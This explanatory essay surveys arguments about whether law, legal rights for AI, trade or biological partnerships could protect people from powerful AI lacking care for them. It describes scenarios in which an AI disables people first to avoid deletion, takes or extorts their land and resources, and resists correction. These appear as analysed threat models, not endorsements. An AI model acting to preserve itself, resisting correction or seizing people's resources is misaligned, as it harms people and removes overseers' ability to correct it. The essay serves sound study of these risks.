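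Shared law gives people protection that doesn't depend on their work. If a robot stole a pensioner's house, other robots might worry about their own property. In Mohseni's model this is a cost to the AI, and at θ = 1 in the ten-times example, it would have to exceed a tenth of the AI's output to protect people.

That might be true if it were hard to change the law for only one group. But lawmakers have often made such exceptions. In the eighteenth century, British law enforced contracts between planters and their London lenders while it treated the enslaved people on the estates as property. The planters didn't seem to worry that slavery made their own property less safe.

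*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, argues that a powerful AI might take someone's land if the land's value to the AI, minus the cost of stealing it, was more than the owner could produce with it. If the land is worth €300 to the AI and €100 to its owner, theft is profitable as long as it costs less than €200. But the AI could also buy the land, and any price between €100 and €300 would leave both better off. Law makes theft expensive, which makes a purchase more likely.

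One of Hanson's readers reasonably objected that if engineers can build robots that reliably obey the law, they can probably give them other values as well. Mohseni makes nearly the same point. Once people have no leverage, either another AI enforces the law, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or obedience is built into each AI, which is a form of alignment. Hanson could still be right that it is easier to build AIs that obey the law than AIs that care about people.

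### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose another legal solution in the *Virginia Law Review*. AI systems are now property, so an owner may delete one that pursues the wrong goal. A powerful enough AI with its own goals would therefore have a reason to disable people first, and people who expected this would have a reason to act before it did.

The model uses invented payoffs. If people and AI leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if they had left each other alone.

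A law against deleting AI systems might not help. It would have to leave an obedient AI with more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and leave people with more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. There is enough to satisfy both if a successful attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue when harmed. An AI could then earn computing time by designing a vaccine, and a court would make the buyer pay. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than an attack. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. For example, Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today.

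Their model has two weaknesses. First, it ignores that later gains are usually worth less than immediate ones. They write that allowing for this would in general just require more trades, but if each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300, and an attack is still better. The argument works only if the value falls by less than about 0.06% per trade, which is possible if trades are very frequent. Second, mutual attack remains stable in the new game, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. So rights make peace possible, but each side has to trust the other to keep it.

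Giving AI systems rights would also cost people income. Owners now collect everything their AI systems earn, but a free AI would keep its earnings, so people who hoped to live on income from capital would have less of it.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of roughly human ability, although they think that stage could last a long time. They accept that rights would not keep people safe once people had nothing to offer. Even an AI that didn't want people's work might trade for their resources, but only until it had bought them all. After that, their argument for continued trade relies on comparative advantage, with the same exception for energy that Noah Smith makes.

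So they and Mohseni disagree less than their titles suggest. Legal rights could help keep the peace while AI still needs people, and Mohseni's model describes what happens as that need disappears. Even while peace lasts, an AI with enough bargaining power could honour every contract and still leave people worse off than before.

### Why an independent AI might leave people alone

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, the researcher Matthew Barnett (2024) also argues for giving AIs legal rights, and he is less worried about what happens after AI stops needing people. He argues in the comments that AIs would then find it easier to harm people but have less reason to. Most people never think about harming hunter-gatherers, who are too few to get in anyone's way, but if hunter-gatherers ran the world's governments, their opponents might have a reason to fight them.

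People destroy wild animals' homes without having anything against the animals, but Barnett gives three reasons why AI systems might treat people better. People, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements. AI systems may develop rules that protect less capable agents, because more capable successors will overtake them too, much as young people respect the old partly because they expect to be old. And people may improve their own abilities with technology. He thinks that even if AI systems extorted resources from people, people would probably be better off than if AI had never existed, because the economy would be so much larger. He admits that he hasn't fully defended this claim.

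The AI researcher Steven Byrnes disagrees with Barnett in the same thread. He thinks human laws work because nearly everyone wants to fit in and only about 1% of people don't care about the rules, which is why most police officers and judges are honest. In a society where 99% didn't care, he argues, the enforcers would break the rules as well. Barnett replies that people follow rules largely because breaking them usually doesn't benefit them, and that AI systems would learn this too. If Byrnes is right, a law might protect people in a human society, but the same law might not protect them among AI systems.

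Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, they keep what they have when bargaining fails, even though nobody needs them. They would be worse off only if the AI wanted their resources. He adds that people may also value being able to correct an AI. An AI with modest goals might give them all the food and housing they want and still resist correction, so they would need it to care about them at least somewhat.

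The history of hunter-gatherers supports Mohseni more than Barnett. Early farmers had no particular reason to harm hunter-gatherers, but they wanted the land and ended up with nearly all of it. Most of the few remaining hunter-gatherers live in places that other people didn't want until recently. An AI that used little land and energy might leave people in peace, as Barnett expects, but one that kept building data centres would eventually have a reason to take the land people live on.

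### Unequal partners in nature

Some very unequal partnerships have lasted a long time, which might seem to count against Mohseni. Salib and Goldstein mention the small cleaner fish that swim into the mouths of predators to eat debris off the predators' teeth. The predator could swallow them at any time, but it needs its teeth cleaned and can't do it itself.

In many partnerships, one side can withhold something if the other cheats. Soybean plants, for example, feed the bacteria in their roots in return for nitrogen. If the bacteria stop supplying it, the plant reduces their oxygen.

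Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, so the cell controls the mitochondria and they can't live outside it. They have survived for well over a billion years because cells still need what they do. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* eventually lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. Farm horses similarly became much rarer once tractors could do their work.

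Domesticated animals have lasted in another way, because people control their breeding. The world has more than a billion sheep, far more than there would be without farming. Biologists usually judge a partnership by survival and reproduction, and sheep have done very well by that measure. But farmers decide which sheep breed and when most of them die, and people who hope for a good future alongside AI presumably want more than a large population. Mohseni expects that if people were the weaker partner in such an arrangement, they would live on the AI's terms.
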